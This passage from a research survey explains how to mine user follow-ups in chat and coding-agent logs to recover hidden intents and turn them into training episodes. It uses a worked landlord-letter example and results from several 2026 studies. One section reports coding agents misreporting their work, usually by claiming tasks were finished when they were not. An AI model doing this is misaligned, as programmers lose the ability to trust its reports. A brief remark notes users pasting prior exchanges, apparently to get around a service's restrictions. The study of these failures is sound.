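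Request quality followed a different pattern. Requests that led to praise scored lowest of the three groups in LMSYS and highest in WildChat, perhaps because WildChat's users praised good answers to hard, specific questions. These comparisons are rough because the researchers sorted the messages using their automatic labels, which must have put some in the wrong group. Partly because of these results, Liu and colleagues used only negative feedback in their training experiments.

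Complaints looked more useful. The assistant had refused the request in fewer than 3% of cases in every group, so most complaints were about answers the user disliked, not refusals. In WildChat, requests that drew complaints were also no worse in quality than random ones, so users who complain there are not simply people who write bad prompts.

### Pushback against coding agents

Baumann and colleagues sorted the user messages in SWE-chat into three kinds of pushback and a category for everything else. In a *correction*, the user gives missing context or a new direction, as in "you changed the wrong file". In a *rejection*, the user refuses the work without saying what would be better, as in "undo that". In a *failure report*, the user says that the result doesn't work, as in "the tests are failing". Failure reports rarely reveal a hidden intent, because nearly everyone wants code that runs.

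Corrections are the most promising category, but the category includes changes of mind. The labelling model's instructions list "on second thought, skip the tests" as an example of a correction, alongside "I said X not Y". They classify "change the button color to blue" as ordinary progress, though the user may have wanted a blue button all along. Under these rules, "Half as long" could easily count as ordinary progress, and the request for a rent reduction, which starts with "Actually", could count as a correction. A researcher who kept only the corrections might then keep the landlord user's probable change of mind and discard "Half as long", which may reflect what its user wanted from the start.

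To validate the labels, two annotators first agreed on definitions using 10 messages and then labelled 90 more separately. They gave the same label to 80 of the 90 (kappa 0.83). When they only had to decide whether a message was pushback, they agreed on 85 (kappa 0.89). They then settled their disagreements and tested language models on all 100 messages, giving the models the whole session up to the message being labelled.

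GPT-5.4, the best of the 2026 models that Baumann and colleagues tested, agreed with the annotators on 74% of the four-way labels and on 83% of the simpler judgements about whether a message was pushback. It was still well short of the 94% agreement between the two annotators. The researchers labelled the full log with Qwen3.5-9B, a much cheaper model, which scored 67% and 79%.

The 46% pushback rate for Claude Code comes from Qwen3.5-9B's labels. Clarifying questions appeared in only 3% of turns, and users interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. All three rates were similar whether the programmer or the agent wrote most of the code. The labelling model got 21% of messages wrong in the test. At that error rate, the true pushback rate could be anywhere from 25%, if every error was a false alarm, to 67%, if every error was a miss. It is probably nearer the middle, since the two kinds of error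 partly cancel out.

The gap between 46% and 3% does not show how often the agent should have asked. A question would not have prevented most crashes, and some programmers could not have said what they wanted until they saw the result. Pushback also varied by topic. Users pushed back after 74% of prompts about the visible parts of a program, such as buttons and layout, possibly because people find it easier to recognise a layout they like than to describe one in advance.

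Interruptions can also help locate misunderstandings. In 14.7% of the turns that users cut short, the agent's last action was to finish planning and prepare to carry out the plan, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all agent actions. Users seem to read the plan, see that it isn't what they meant and stop the agent before it changes any code. An interruption contains no words, so a researcher has to look for the intent in the next message.

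### Looking for whole misunderstandings

Users sometimes need several messages to sort out one misunderstanding, and labeling each message separately hides this. Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read each of 20,574 coding sessions as a whole and record every breakdown between the programmer and the agent, with quotations as evidence. They call a breakdown *misalignment* only if the programmer objected to it in the log. The agent must also have gone against an instruction or an intention, which is what the programmer meant beyond the literal words. They left out broader preferences and values because chat logs aren't reliable evidence of them.

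GPT-5.4 recorded 29,896 breakdowns. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each one and kept 16,118, or 54%. About 42% of the rejected records came mainly from the model applying its own idea of good behaviour, for example by criticising an agent for an unrequested action that the programmer had not objected to. The other 58% depended on information missing from the log. For instance, the model often claimed that an agent had not done a task that it might have done outside the recorded chat.

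Two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 kept records to be genuine. They also rated how completely the method covered 30 sessions, giving an average of 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. When the researchers removed the list of common mistakes from the instructions for the second pass, the model kept 74% of the records instead of 56% in the same test. They read 30 of the newly kept records and found that 27 were false.

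This method finds far fewer problems than the SWE-chat labels do. In sessions with command-line agents, most of them from an early release of SWE-chat, Tang and colleagues found about 5 breakdowns per 100 turns. The counts differ partly because one breakdown can include several messages of pushback, and partly because Tang and colleagues discarded doubtful cases. The stricter method is better for mining, since each false case could become a training episode that teaches the assistant something the user never wanted.

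Most of the breakdowns did not involve a hidden intent. The most common kind, at 38%, was breaking a rule that the programmer had stated explicitly, and a question would have been useless there because the agent already had the answer. In 23% of cases the agent misreported its own work, usually by saying that it had finished when it hadn't, and in 18% it wrote faulty code. The agent misread what the programmer wanted in 27%. (A breakdown could be of more than one kind.)

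In one of these misreadings, a programmer asked whether a page of memes could be paginated, and the agent added infinite scrolling, which loads more memes as the user moves down the page. The programmer then asked, "how do i navigate to the next page!?" This message is a question with none of the usual words of complaint, so a search for words like "wrong" or "undo" would miss it. A reader needs the original request and the agent's reply to see that the programmer had expected page buttons. The agent could have learned this by asking "Page buttons or continuous scrolling?" before writing any code.

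Tang and colleagues traced 44% of the misreadings to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction. That is roughly 1,900 cases, or one for every 11 sessions, and about 12% of all breakdowns. The figure is uncertain because causes are hard to judge from a log. The two experts gave the same cause only 65% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched their agreed answer 72% of the time. The model could not determine the cause of another 27% of all breakdowns, some of which may also have started with a vague request.

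## Telling the original intent from a change of mind

After finding a follow-up that corrects or restates a request, the researcher has to decide whether the user already wanted the new thing when writing the opening request. The log doesn't record this, so the researcher can only infer it from the user's words, and people who want quite different things can write the same words.

### What "softer" is evidence for

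In the notation for the landlord log, u₁ is the opening request, m₁ is the reply and u₂ is the follow-up. Let i stand for something the user may have wanted at the start. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, gives

P(i | u₁, m₁, u₂) ∝ P(i | u₁) × P(u₂ | i, u₁, m₁)

The left side is the probability that the user had intent i, given all three messages. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the *prior*, the share of people sending this request who have that intent. The second is the probability that a user with that intent would write this follow-up after this reply. The researcher multiplies the two factors for every possible intent, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

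Strictly, the formula should also include the probability that the assistant sends m₁ to a user with intent i. This term cancels because the assistant's reply is based only on the request, so the probability is the same for every intent. It would not cancel if the reply were also based on the user's earlier conversations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the people who ask a chatbot for a letter to their landlord about the heating want a gentle one from the start. The chatbot gives everyone a stern draft. Half of that 30% then ask for a softer letter, and so do 10% of the others, who only wanted one after reading the draft. The requests come from 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 of all users in the first case and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 in the second. A user who asks for a softer letter therefore wanted one from the start with probability 0.15 / 0.22, or about 0.68, and roughly a third of these requests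 come from people who changed their minds.

The probability depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If only 10% of users wanted a gentle letter from the start, it drops to 0.36, and if half did, it rises to 0.83. It also depends on the draft. Suppose the assistant had written a letter threatening to take the landlord to court, and 60% of the users who wanted a gentle letter objected, along with 40% of everyone else. The probability would fall to 0.39, even though more people complained. When almost everybody dislikes a reply, a complaint about it is weak evidence of what any one user originally wanted.

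Real follow-ups depend heavily on the reply before them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, hid the assistant's last reply from a language model and measured how much worse it predicted what users in LMSYS-Chat-1M wrote next. The probability the model gave each token fell on average by about a third for messages that corrected the assistant and by about half for messages that accepted or acknowledged the reply.

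The formula also applies to users who don't object. In the first example, half of those who wanted a gentle letter and 90% of the others don't object to the stern draft's tone. The probability that a user who doesn't object wanted a gentle letter is 0.15 / 0.78, or 0.19. This is lower than the initial 0.30 but still well above zero, which is another reason not to label silent conversations "satisfied".

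The landlord user's actual message, follow-up A, also gives a reason that predates the chat, being behind on rent. If 20% of the users who wanted a gentle letter all along would ask for one and give this kind of reason, compared with 2% of the others, the probability that this user wanted one all along rises to 0.06 / 0.074, or 0.81. It is not certain because someone could be behind on rent before the chat but only come to want a gentle letter during it.

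### Wants that the reply creates

Sometimes the assistant's reply almost certainly produced the user's wish. Wang and colleagues give an example in which an assistant outlines a fantasy novel whose teenage hero accidentally causes an earthquake. A simulated user replies, "Write it again, but make sure there is no mention of earthquakes." A person may have disliked stories about earthquakes for years, but hardly anyone who asks for a story is already thinking of banning earthquakes from it, and an assistant that asked about them beforehand would seem very odd.

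Shopping logs record an action at the end, such as a purchase, which chat logs mostly lack. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used records from a video platform with a built-in shop. It kept 5,648 sessions in which a user searched at least twice, looked at ten or more products or videos, and bought something within 30 minutes of the first search. From each session, GPT-4.1 then picked the earliest search that fitted the purchase, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and the last search that explicitly named a product, such as "oversized long-sleeve".

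To check this step, two annotators independently picked the searches for 100 sessions. They chose exactly the same pair 91% of the time. A third annotator settled the disagreements, and GPT-4.1 matched the final human answers 93% of the time.

So people can agree on which searches go with a purchase, but the annotators could not judge whether the user already wanted that item when typing the first search. They could see what the user had bought, and a search for a campus outfit fits thousands of garments. The user may have pictured a long-sleeved top from the start, or may have noticed one in the fourth video. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that purchases depend partly on what the platform ranks highly and has in stock.

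Their filters also remove the clearest changes of mind. They discard any session in which no search matches the purchase, so the data leaves out a shopper who searched only for a raincoat and then bought headphones. After such filtering, one would expect high agreement on the remaining sessions.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether language models could pick out the purchased product from those the user had viewed, about 14 on average. Random picks would be right about 7% of the time. Given the early search and a selection of the user's past activity, eight models put the right product first in 22% to 26% of sessions. With the late search, they did so in 34% to 37%. The late search contains information that the early one lacks, but it could be a detail the user had left out or one the user had just learned.

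The users' past activity offers a partial answer. UniSAR, a recommendation model that the researchers trained on the platform's records, ranked the right product first in 14% of sessions when it had only the early search, and in 26% when it also had the user's history. Some of what decided the purchase must therefore have existed before the session. But a history of buying loose clothes is evidence of a lasting taste, which is less specific than an intent. An assistant could have learned of that taste by asking only if the user could have put it into words.

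### Wants that the assistant met by luck

Users seldom mention the details that a reply got right. Suppose the user writing to the landlord had five unstated wishes: that the letter be gentle, be short, be in English, address the landlord by first name, and give a date by which the heating should work. If the assistant guesses three of them correctly and the user mentions only one of the other two, the researcher can recover only one of the five wishes from the log.

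The recovered intent is then true but partial, and treating it as complete is risky. If a training episode's whole hidden intent is "a gentle letter", a gentle three-page letter that uses the wrong name and sets no date would get full marks, though the original user would have rejected it. Researchers will recover even less of the intent from conversations with better assistants, because users will have fewer mistakes to mention.

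The researcher can record the recovered wish as one known detail and mark everything else as unknown. The parts of the draft that the user left unchanged can add a little more. A user who read it closely enough to object to its tone probably also saw the name at the top, so leaving the name alone is some evidence that it was acceptable, but poor evidence that the user had thought about it beforehand.

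### Wants that the user gave up

People also settle for less than they wanted. After follow-up A, the assistant might soften two sentences and leave the rest of the complaint unchanged. If the tenant is tired of the exchange and sends the letter anyway, the last draft in the log looks like what they wanted.

SWE-chat shows why final versions are hard to interpret. In sessions where an agent wrote nearly all the code, programmers committed 65% of its lines, compared with 56% in sessions where they also wrote some code themselves. The agent's code may have been closer to what the programmers wanted in the first group, but Baumann and colleagues point out that the programmers may have checked it less carefully. If so, treating committed code as what the programmer wanted would sometimes record inattention as a preference.

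For this reason, users' own words are usually a better guide to what they meant than the version they finally accepted. But even those words can understate what the user wanted. Someone who has learned to expect little from a chatbot may write "a bit softer" when they would have liked a completely different letter.

### How often users change their minds

Baumann and colleagues give a rough count of changes of mind among programmers. They had GPT-5.4 read a timeline of each session and put the user into one of four categories: the expert nitpickers; vague requesters, who leave most decisions to the agent; mind changers, who alter the goal itself or reverse earlier instructions; and "other", for sessions that are too short to judge or fit nowhere else.

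Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and for 8.0% of the others. The overall rate was between 6% and 7%. The lower rate in the first group may mean that people who hand over nearly all the coding have simpler goals, or that they look at the code less and find less in it to reconsider.

More than 6% or 7% of follow-ups may express new wishes, because GPT-5.4 was told to choose the dominant pattern in each session and not to make too much of an isolated incident. A programmer who reversed one decision among twenty corrections would still count as a nitpicker. The mind changer category also concerns the overall goal. The landlord user always wanted a letter about the heating, so even the late request for a rent reduction might not make them a mind changer.

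The labels are also unreliable. Two annotators agreed on 79% of 90 sessions, and GPT-5.4 matched the settled human labels on 69 of 100. With nearly a third of the model's labels wrong, mislabeled sessions from the larger categories could make up much of such a small category. The model could also have missed many users who did change their minds.

One of Baumann and colleagues' examples of a mind changer can be read another way. The user first asks the agent to hide a command in a command-line tool and later asks it to remove the command entirely. The user may have decided halfway through that hiding it wasn't enough, or may have wanted it gone from the start and cautiously tried the reversible step first.

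Other labelling schemes have the same trouble. Wang and colleagues sorted user messages into six types by their role in the conversation. In a *repair*, the user indicates that the assistant got something wrong. In an *amendment*, the user refines, extends or changes the task without indicating a mistake. Three experts labelled 1,315 messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the researchers compared the experts' labels with those of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B.

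When the model could read the message, it agreed with the experts 87.9% of the time (kappa 0.82). When it had to predict the type of the next message from only a user profile and the conversation up to that point, it still agreed 71.4% of the time (kappa 0.60). The type of a user's next message is therefore often predictable from this context, and reading the message resolves many of the remaining cases. These results are encouraging for using a cheap model to find corrections.

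Labeling a message as an amendment doesn't help much in telling when the user formed a wish, because both old and new wishes turn up as amendments. One of the researchers' examples is "Could we focus on Southeast Asia instead?", from a person planning a holiday. That person may have had Southeast Asia in mind all along or thought of it after reading the assistant's suggestions. The researchers' example of a repair is a complaint that an option costs too much for the user's budget, which the user had already mentioned. The model labeled 42% of the user messages in the log as amendments and only 5% as repairs.

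### Wants that a model could have guessed

A user may have wanted something from the start without the assistant needing to ask about it, because the assistant could have worked it out. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how often this happens. They took 1,000 complaints and corrections from real English conversations and had models revise the reply that prompted each one, once with the user's feedback and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision fixed the problem.

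Gemini 3 Flash dealt with 70% of the problems without seeing the feedback and 89% with it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 26% and 53%. This suggests that most of the complaints were about faults a good model could find by itself if told to look again. The 19-point gap for Gemini 3 Flash is an estimate of the share of problems that needed information only the user could supply.

The estimate probably understates the value of asking about hidden intents, because the researchers first removed feedback that wouldn't apply to everyone with the same question, which left 47.9% of it. Their example of such feedback is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. This is a clear hidden intent, since the user was presumably already vegan and one question about diet would have revealed it. A model couldn't guess it from a request for pasta, so the gap for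 wishes of this kind should be larger than 19 points.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand. Human and model verdicts agreed poorly on 63 real examples (kappa 0.24). Kappa was 0.81 on a separate set of conversations in which the researchers had planted errors in good answers. The percentages for real conversations are therefore approximate, though the planted errors produced the same pattern.

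Models also repaired more of the planted errors when the feedback was more specific. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86% with no feedback, 90% when told only that something was wrong, 93% when told what was wrong, and 96% when told how to fix it. The corresponding rates for Qwen3-8B were 49%, 60%, 66% and 81%. Feedback like "Softer, I'm behind on rent" therefore helps far more than "That's no good", especially with a weak model.

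Automatic judges had trouble recognising improvements of this kind. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the real conversations in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro both revisions and the user's request, without the feedback. Counting ties as misses, it preferred the successful revision in 34% of the cases from Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of those from Qwen3-8B. Some of these misses may be mistakes by the first judge, given the low kappa.

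A model that judges whether a follow-up reveals an original wish will probably have a milder form of the same problem. Seeing the follow-up helps, but the model must still estimate how many people would have wanted such a thing beforehand, and its estimate may be too low for wishes it would not have generated on its own.

### Counting every later wish as original

Two papers on changing requests show the drawbacks of treating everything a user asks for later as part of the hidden intent, without judging whether the user changed their mind. However, both use constructed conversations, and neither is about mining logs.

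*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes between revealing a detail, revising one and switching to another task. In its example, a user is looking for a restaurant in New York. Saying "I am vegan" reveals a detail without changing what the user wants. Moving the search to Brooklyn is a revision, and asking the assistant to book a table is a switch.

A user might write "Find me a restaurant in New York" and later ask for vegan food, a location in Brooklyn, and a booking. If all of these counted as the original intent, a model trained on the conversation would be rewarded for asking about diet, which is useful, but also for questioning the location the user had just given. Over many such conversations, it would learn to question details that people had stated clearly and meant.

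The same example would be hard to classify in a real log, because Brooklyn is part of New York City and a real user might have meant Brooklyn from the beginning and named the city out of habit. Tack and colleagues know that the change is a revision because they built their conversations backwards, putting a finished task from an existing test at the end and making up earlier values for the user to revise. They also gave their simulated users phrases that signal the type of change, such as "Wait, I forgot to mention" for a revealed detail. Real users often leave out such phrases.

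Even in these tidy conversations, models became less accurate. After two changes of each kind, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 80.5% on school mathematics problems and from 86% to 80% on programming tasks. The drop varied widely between models and subjects, and some programming scores fell sharply because the models ran out of allowed actions.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user proposes a change and then accepts or rejects it. In one problem, a user is buying four bags for $300 in total, then suggests buying two. The right answer is $150 if the user accepts the change and still $300 if the user rejects it. The researchers built 414 such tasks, covering mathematics, code, databases and instructions to software tools.

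Eight models solved 55.4% of the tasks on average when the details arrived over several messages and no change was proposed. They solved 49.9% when a change was proposed and the user accepted it, and 47.4% when the user rejected it. The models' new mistakes often contained the rejected or outdated detail, as if everything the user had mentioned still applied. Part of the drop comes from the extra conversation itself, since two harmless clarifying messages in the same place lowered accuracy to 51.0%. Accuracy was about one point lower than that with an accepted change and nearly four points lower with a rejected one.

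Mining every later wish would put the same confusion into the training data. It would record "two bags" as the hidden intent in both versions of the conversation, and so mark $300 as a wrong answer to the opening request when it was the right one. The user who rejected the idea never settled on two bags, and the user who accepted it would have said "four" if the assistant had asked at the start.

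Chen and colleagues also trained models to make this distinction. One copy of a model read the full conversation and learned to match the predictions of a frozen copy, which saw a single message containing only the requirements still in force. This raised accuracy by 10.8 points on average across four models. The average includes conversations without any proposed change, so it does not measure how much the models gained from handling changes of mind correctly.

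### Measuring the chances

None of these studies recorded what users wanted before they saw a reply, so none can show how often a wish expressed later was there from the start. Agreement between annotators, whether they are labelling feedback or matching searches to purchases, doesn't show this either, because careful annotators can make the same wrong guess about what a user wanted.

An experiment could replace the invented numbers in the landlord example with estimates. Researchers would recruit people who need such a letter and ask a random half of them, before the draft, whether it should be firm or friendly. The assistant would not see the answers, so everyone would get the same stern draft. The share who said "friendly" would estimate the prior. The later messages from those people and from the others would estimate the two chances in the formula.

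Asking about tone might make people notice it and so change how they react to the draft. The half who weren't asked would provide a check: with the invented numbers, 22% of them should request a softer letter (0.15 + 0.07), and a much higher rate among those who were asked would show that the question had influenced them. This should be a paid study, since a live chatbot that asked for a preference and then ignored it would annoy its users. The results would apply only to one kind of request and one style of draft, so researchers would need to repeat the study for the most common kinds.

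### Deciding on the four follow-ups

Until such measurements exist, researchers have to judge cases one at a time, and running the checks in a fixed order makes their judgements more consistent.

1. Read to the end of the conversation. If the user later withdraws the wish, discard it.
2. Compare the wish with the opening request and the reply. If it contradicts something the user stated at the start, or concerns something that only the reply brought in, treat it as a change of mind and discard it.
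3. Have a model revise the reply without seeing the follow-up. If it makes the same change, the assistant could probably have managed without a question, and the case doesn't belong in episodes meant to teach asking.
4. Look for anything that dates the wish. A long-standing fact or "I forgot to mention" points to the start of the conversation, and "on second thought" points to a later moment.
5. Estimate the probability that the wish was original, and keep the case only if it passes a threshold set in advance.

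The threshold for keeping a case depends on how much harm a false episode does. If a genuine episode brings benefit b and a false one does harm h, keeping a case that is genuine with probability p is worthwhile when p × b > (1 − p) × h, or p > h / (b + h). If a false episode does twice as much harm as a genuine one does good, the threshold is two-thirds.

The table applies the formula to the landlord conversation. All the probabilities are invented, and another researcher could reasonably choose others.

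| Follow-up | Prior that the wish was original | Chance of writing this if it was | Chance of writing this if it wasn't | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Softer, I'm behind on rent and don't want to annoy him" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.81 | Keep |
| B: "Half as long" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.46 | Discard |
| C: "Now in Polish" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | Discard unless another message explains it |
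| D: "Actually, ask for a rent reduction too" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Discard |

Follow-up A passes because of the reason the user gives. The researcher would record a gentle tone and the unpaid rent as known details and leave everything else about the letter open.

For B, the chances are closer together because many people notice that a letter is too long only when they see it. The distinction also matters less here, because a shorter first draft would have suited this user whether they wanted a short letter from the start or only after seeing the long one. B can therefore still count as evidence that the assistant writes too much, though it is a poor example for teaching the assistant to ask questions.

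C has a low prior because few people who write to a chatbot in English need a letter in Polish. But someone who did need one would almost have to say so, which raises the probability of C to 0.58. One more message, such as "He doesn't read English", could decide the case.

D still looks like a change of mind, and by then the user had read four drafts, any of which could have prompted it. If the user had instead written "I forgot to say, he promised me a reduction in March", the researcher should keep it as part of the original intent.

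Researchers should leave discarded cases unlabelled, like the silent conversations. Discarding also loses genuine cases. Of 1,000 users in the example, 220 ask for a softer letter, and 150 of them wanted one from the start. Only 74 give a reason like the one in A, and 60 of those wanted a softer letter from the start. The other 146 each have a 0.62 probability of having wanted one from the start, just under the threshold, so the researcher discards 90 genuine cases to avoid 56 false ones. The remaining cases come from people who explain themselves to a chatbot, and an assistant trained on them will learn more about those people's wishes than about anyone else's.

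## Turning a logged conversation into a training episode

Once a researcher has decided to trust a follow-up, such as the landlord user's request for a softer letter (follow-up A), they can turn the conversation into a training episode. In the log, the user reveals their wishes one at a time in response to each draft. The episode has to state those wishes as they were before the first draft, because that is when the model can ask about them.

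### Cutting at the opening request

The researcher cuts the conversation just after the opening request, since the model in training must not see the later messages. This is easy when a conversation contains one task, but many contain several. *ShareChat* (2025), the paper behind the collection of that name, includes a prompt for having a language model list the user's distinct goals in order, starting with the first real request and skipping messages such as "Hello". In the prompt's example, a user asks how to reverse a list in Python and then asks about the weather in Tokyo. These are separate goals, so an episode about the list should use nothing from the weather question onwards. The landlord user's four follow-ups all concern one letter, so that conversation has a single goal.

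The researcher should copy the opening request word for word, typos included. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), a model instead generates the opening from a summary of the whole conversation. That is reasonable for studying simulated users, but a generated opening may reveal more of the task than a real one. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues found that real users in a sample of shorter conversations had covered 56% of the parts of their task by the end of the first message, compared with 70% to 77% for ordinary assistant models told to play the user. The fuller openings would leave the trainee less to ask about.

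A user's first message can also contain the corrections that the cut is meant to hide. Gul and colleagues noticed that some WildChat users pasted a whole earlier exchange into their first message, perhaps to get around the service's restrictions. They removed these conversations, along with repeated templates, toxic text, conversations in other languages and those with only one user message. This left 199,249 of 3,199,860 conversations, or about 6%.

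### Collecting the details

Next, the researcher gathers what the follow-ups reveal. One quick way is to label every reaction, as Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) did in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 238,636 user reactions in WildChat. About 14% were critiques and 1% praise, and for these the model also summarised the user's point in two to five words, such as "Missing JSON format". Such labels help the researcher find useful follow-ups, but an episode needs the user's own words because a summary that short can omit important details. For follow-up A, it might be "Tone too stern", which leaves out the unpaid rent. The rent is the best evidence that the wish predates the draft, and it is what the user would talk about if a model asked how things stood with the landlord.

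The researcher then writes each thing the user revealed as a separate detail. In follow-up A, the first detail is that the letter should be gentle, and the second is that the user is behind on rent and doesn't want to annoy the landlord. These are separate because a question may elicit only one of them.

Corrections also need rewording, because users write them in comparison with a draft. "Softer" means softer than the stern letter, so it would make no sense coming from a simulated user who hasn't seen a letter yet. The record should use "gentle" instead. "Half as long" is harder to reword. If the draft was 400 words, the researcher could write "about 200 words", but the user never gave a number and might have been happy with 250.

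### A sentence or a list

Researchers who build simulated users have written intents in several ways. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o reads a whole WildChat conversation, including the assistant's replies, and reduces it to one generic sentence. In one example, a user asks whether a drug called Allertine causes weight gain, whether antihistamines do, and how much weight they could lose by cutting out sugar for 40 days. GPT-4o writes that the user wants information about strategies for losing weight and the effect of certain drugs on weight gain, leaving out the drug's name and the 40 days.

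Naous and colleagues left such details out deliberately. They were training a model to write like a user, and a model given every detail would just repeat them, while a model given no intent would be impossible to steer towards a task. The generic sentence helped their model predict what real users wrote. On a separate collection of conversations called PRISM, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell from 14.92 to 7.42. Part of that gain is expected, because the sentence summarises the same messages that the model then has to predict.

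Gul and colleagues keep two versions of the user's intent. A language model writes the first, a generic sentence, from the user's messages alone so that the assistant's text doesn't influence it. A second model lists the user's precise goals, then rewrites each in generic terms so that the list reveals no specifics that the sentence leaves out. The simulated user sees only the sentence, and a judge checks its messages against the list. This stops the simulated user from scoring well by copying, but it means that even the list, which they call fully specified, has lost most of its specifics.

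The table shows what each method might produce for the landlord conversation. The wording is invented.

| Version | Landlord conversation | What it loses for teaching a model to ask |
|---|---|---|
| One generic sentence | You want help with a letter to your landlord | The answer to any question about the letter |
| Generic list | You want a letter drafted. You want to adjust its tone | Whether the tone should be softer or firmer |
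| Precise list, before the goals become generic | You want a softer letter because you are behind on rent. You want it half as long, in Polish, and with a request for a rent reduction | Which wishes the user had at the start |

If a model asks "Firm or friendly?", a simulated user working from either generic version would have to make up an answer, and the judge would have nothing to check it against. The precise list contains the answer but presents the rent reduction as though the user had planned it from the start.

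A model that reads only the user's messages can't tell what a reply such as "the second one, but shorter" refers to, because it hasn't seen the assistant's list of options. It might be better to let the model read both sides of the conversation and require it to quote the user for every detail it records.

### Removing new tasks and changes of mind

A summary of a whole conversation can merge separate tasks. In one of the examples that Gul and colleagues give their model, a user asks several questions about the online grocer Ocado and then moves on to Airbnb. The summary accurately describes someone interested in both companies. But if it were used as the hidden intent behind the opening question, "have ocado used paid advertising", it would imply that the user had held back an interest in Airbnb, and a good assistant would be marked down for not asking about it.

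For each follow-up, the researcher should record why it was kept or removed. The checks on when a user formed a wish have already removed three of the landlord user's four follow-ups, including the request for a rent reduction, which was probably a change of mind.

A training episode can include a user's change of mind without treating it as something they wanted from the start. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replays recorded coding sessions with new agents. Language models draft, review and revise a list of what the user wanted. Each item can have conditions for when the user would raise or drop it, and the simulated user can't mention an item until its conditions hold. In the landlord record, the rent reduction could have the condition "the user has read a mild draft". The model would have to handle the request when the user raised it, without having to discover it at the start. But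 the condition is itself a guess, since any of the four drafts could have prompted the idea.

### The record for the landlord letter

Finally, the researcher decides what counts as success before seeing any model's attempt. How a model reached the right answer matters as well as the answer itself. *π-Bench* (2026), a test for AI personal assistants, starts with hidden intents that are absent from the first request and sorts each one by whether the assistant met it without being told, drew it out with a question, or needed the user to state it. The landlord record uses the same scheme.

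| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Opening request | "Write a letter to my landlord about the heating" |
| Hidden detail 1 | The letter should be gentle |
| Hidden detail 2 | The user is behind on rent and doesn't want to annoy the landlord |
| Source | "Softer, I'm behind on rent and don't want to annoy him" |
| Probability that the user wanted a gentle letter from the start | 0.81 (from the invented numbers) |
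| When the simulated user reveals the details | Detail 1 if the model asks about tone; both if it asks how the user gets on with the landlord |
| Unknown | What is wrong with the heating, length, language, form of address, any deadline, whether to mention the rent |
| Left out | "Half as long" (0.46), "Now in Polish" (0.58), the rent reduction (0.25) |
| A letter passes if | It raises the heating problem and a landlord would find it friendly |
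| Not scored | Everything under "Unknown" |
| How the tone came out | Guessed, asked or told (a judge fills this in after each attempt) |

The requirement to raise the heating problem comes from the opening request. Without it, a charming letter that never mentioned the heating would pass.

A model could pass this episode every time by writing gentle letters to all landlords, without learning to ask about tone. Other episodes from the same log would mostly reward this too, because users who are always given stern drafts will mostly ask for softer ones. The researcher also needs episodes that open in a similar way but have the opposite intent, taken from conversations in which the assistant wrote a friendly letter and the user wanted a firmer one. If the two kinds were equally common, a model that always wrote gently would pass only half the episodes, while one that asked about tone could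 pass nearly all of them.

### SWE-Together, a worked pipeline

Coding sessions are easier to turn into episodes than letters, because a program either behaves as the user wanted or doesn't. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 11,260 recorded sessions from four public sources, the largest being an early release of SWE-chat, and ended with 109 tasks, or 0.97%.

The work had three stages:

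1. Fixed rules removed sessions with too few real user messages, no code changes, or no identifiable public and reasonably mature repository. They also removed sessions in which the user had written most of the final code.
2. A language model read a short summary of each remaining session and judged whether its main result could be reproduced on an isolated computer. It rejected work that depended on private passwords, live services or managing requests on GitHub.
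3. An AI agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. It copied the repository as it stood at a fixed point in its history, found out how to run the code, wrote tests, and prepared instructions for a simulated user.

Each finished task opens with the user's first message. It also lists the user's separate requests and gives a *trigger condition* for each later message, describing when the user would send it. For the landlord letter, a trigger might read, "If the draft is stern, ask for a softer one and mention the rent." If the draft is already gentle, the simulated user says nothing about tone. A trigger like this applies only after a mistake, so it doesn't tell the simulated user how to respond if the agent asks a question before drafting anything.

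Each attempt is scored with a *rubric*, a list of goals with weights that add up to 1. A language model writes the rubric once per task, before any agent has tried the task, so nobody can tailor the goals to a particular attempt. A judge later marks each goal as met or unmet, and the score is the sum of the weights of the goals met. If three goals have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an agent that meets the first and last scores 0.7, which is below the pass mark of 0.85. The judge can also run the code instead of relying on tests alone, because some tests require an incidental choice, such as how the code is organised, and others require behaviour that the user never requested.

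Wu and colleagues also check how closely the simulated user followed the original one, with a score they call Intent Coverage:

Intent Coverage = 0.70 × recall + 0.30 × precision

Recall is the share of the original user's requests that the simulated user expressed, and precision reflects how well its messages stayed within what the original user wanted. Suppose the original user made five equally important requests and the simulated user expressed four of them. Recall is then 0.80. If the simulated user sent six messages and four were within scope, precision is about 0.67. Intent Coverage is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.76. Recall has the larger weight because a missing request changes the agent's task.

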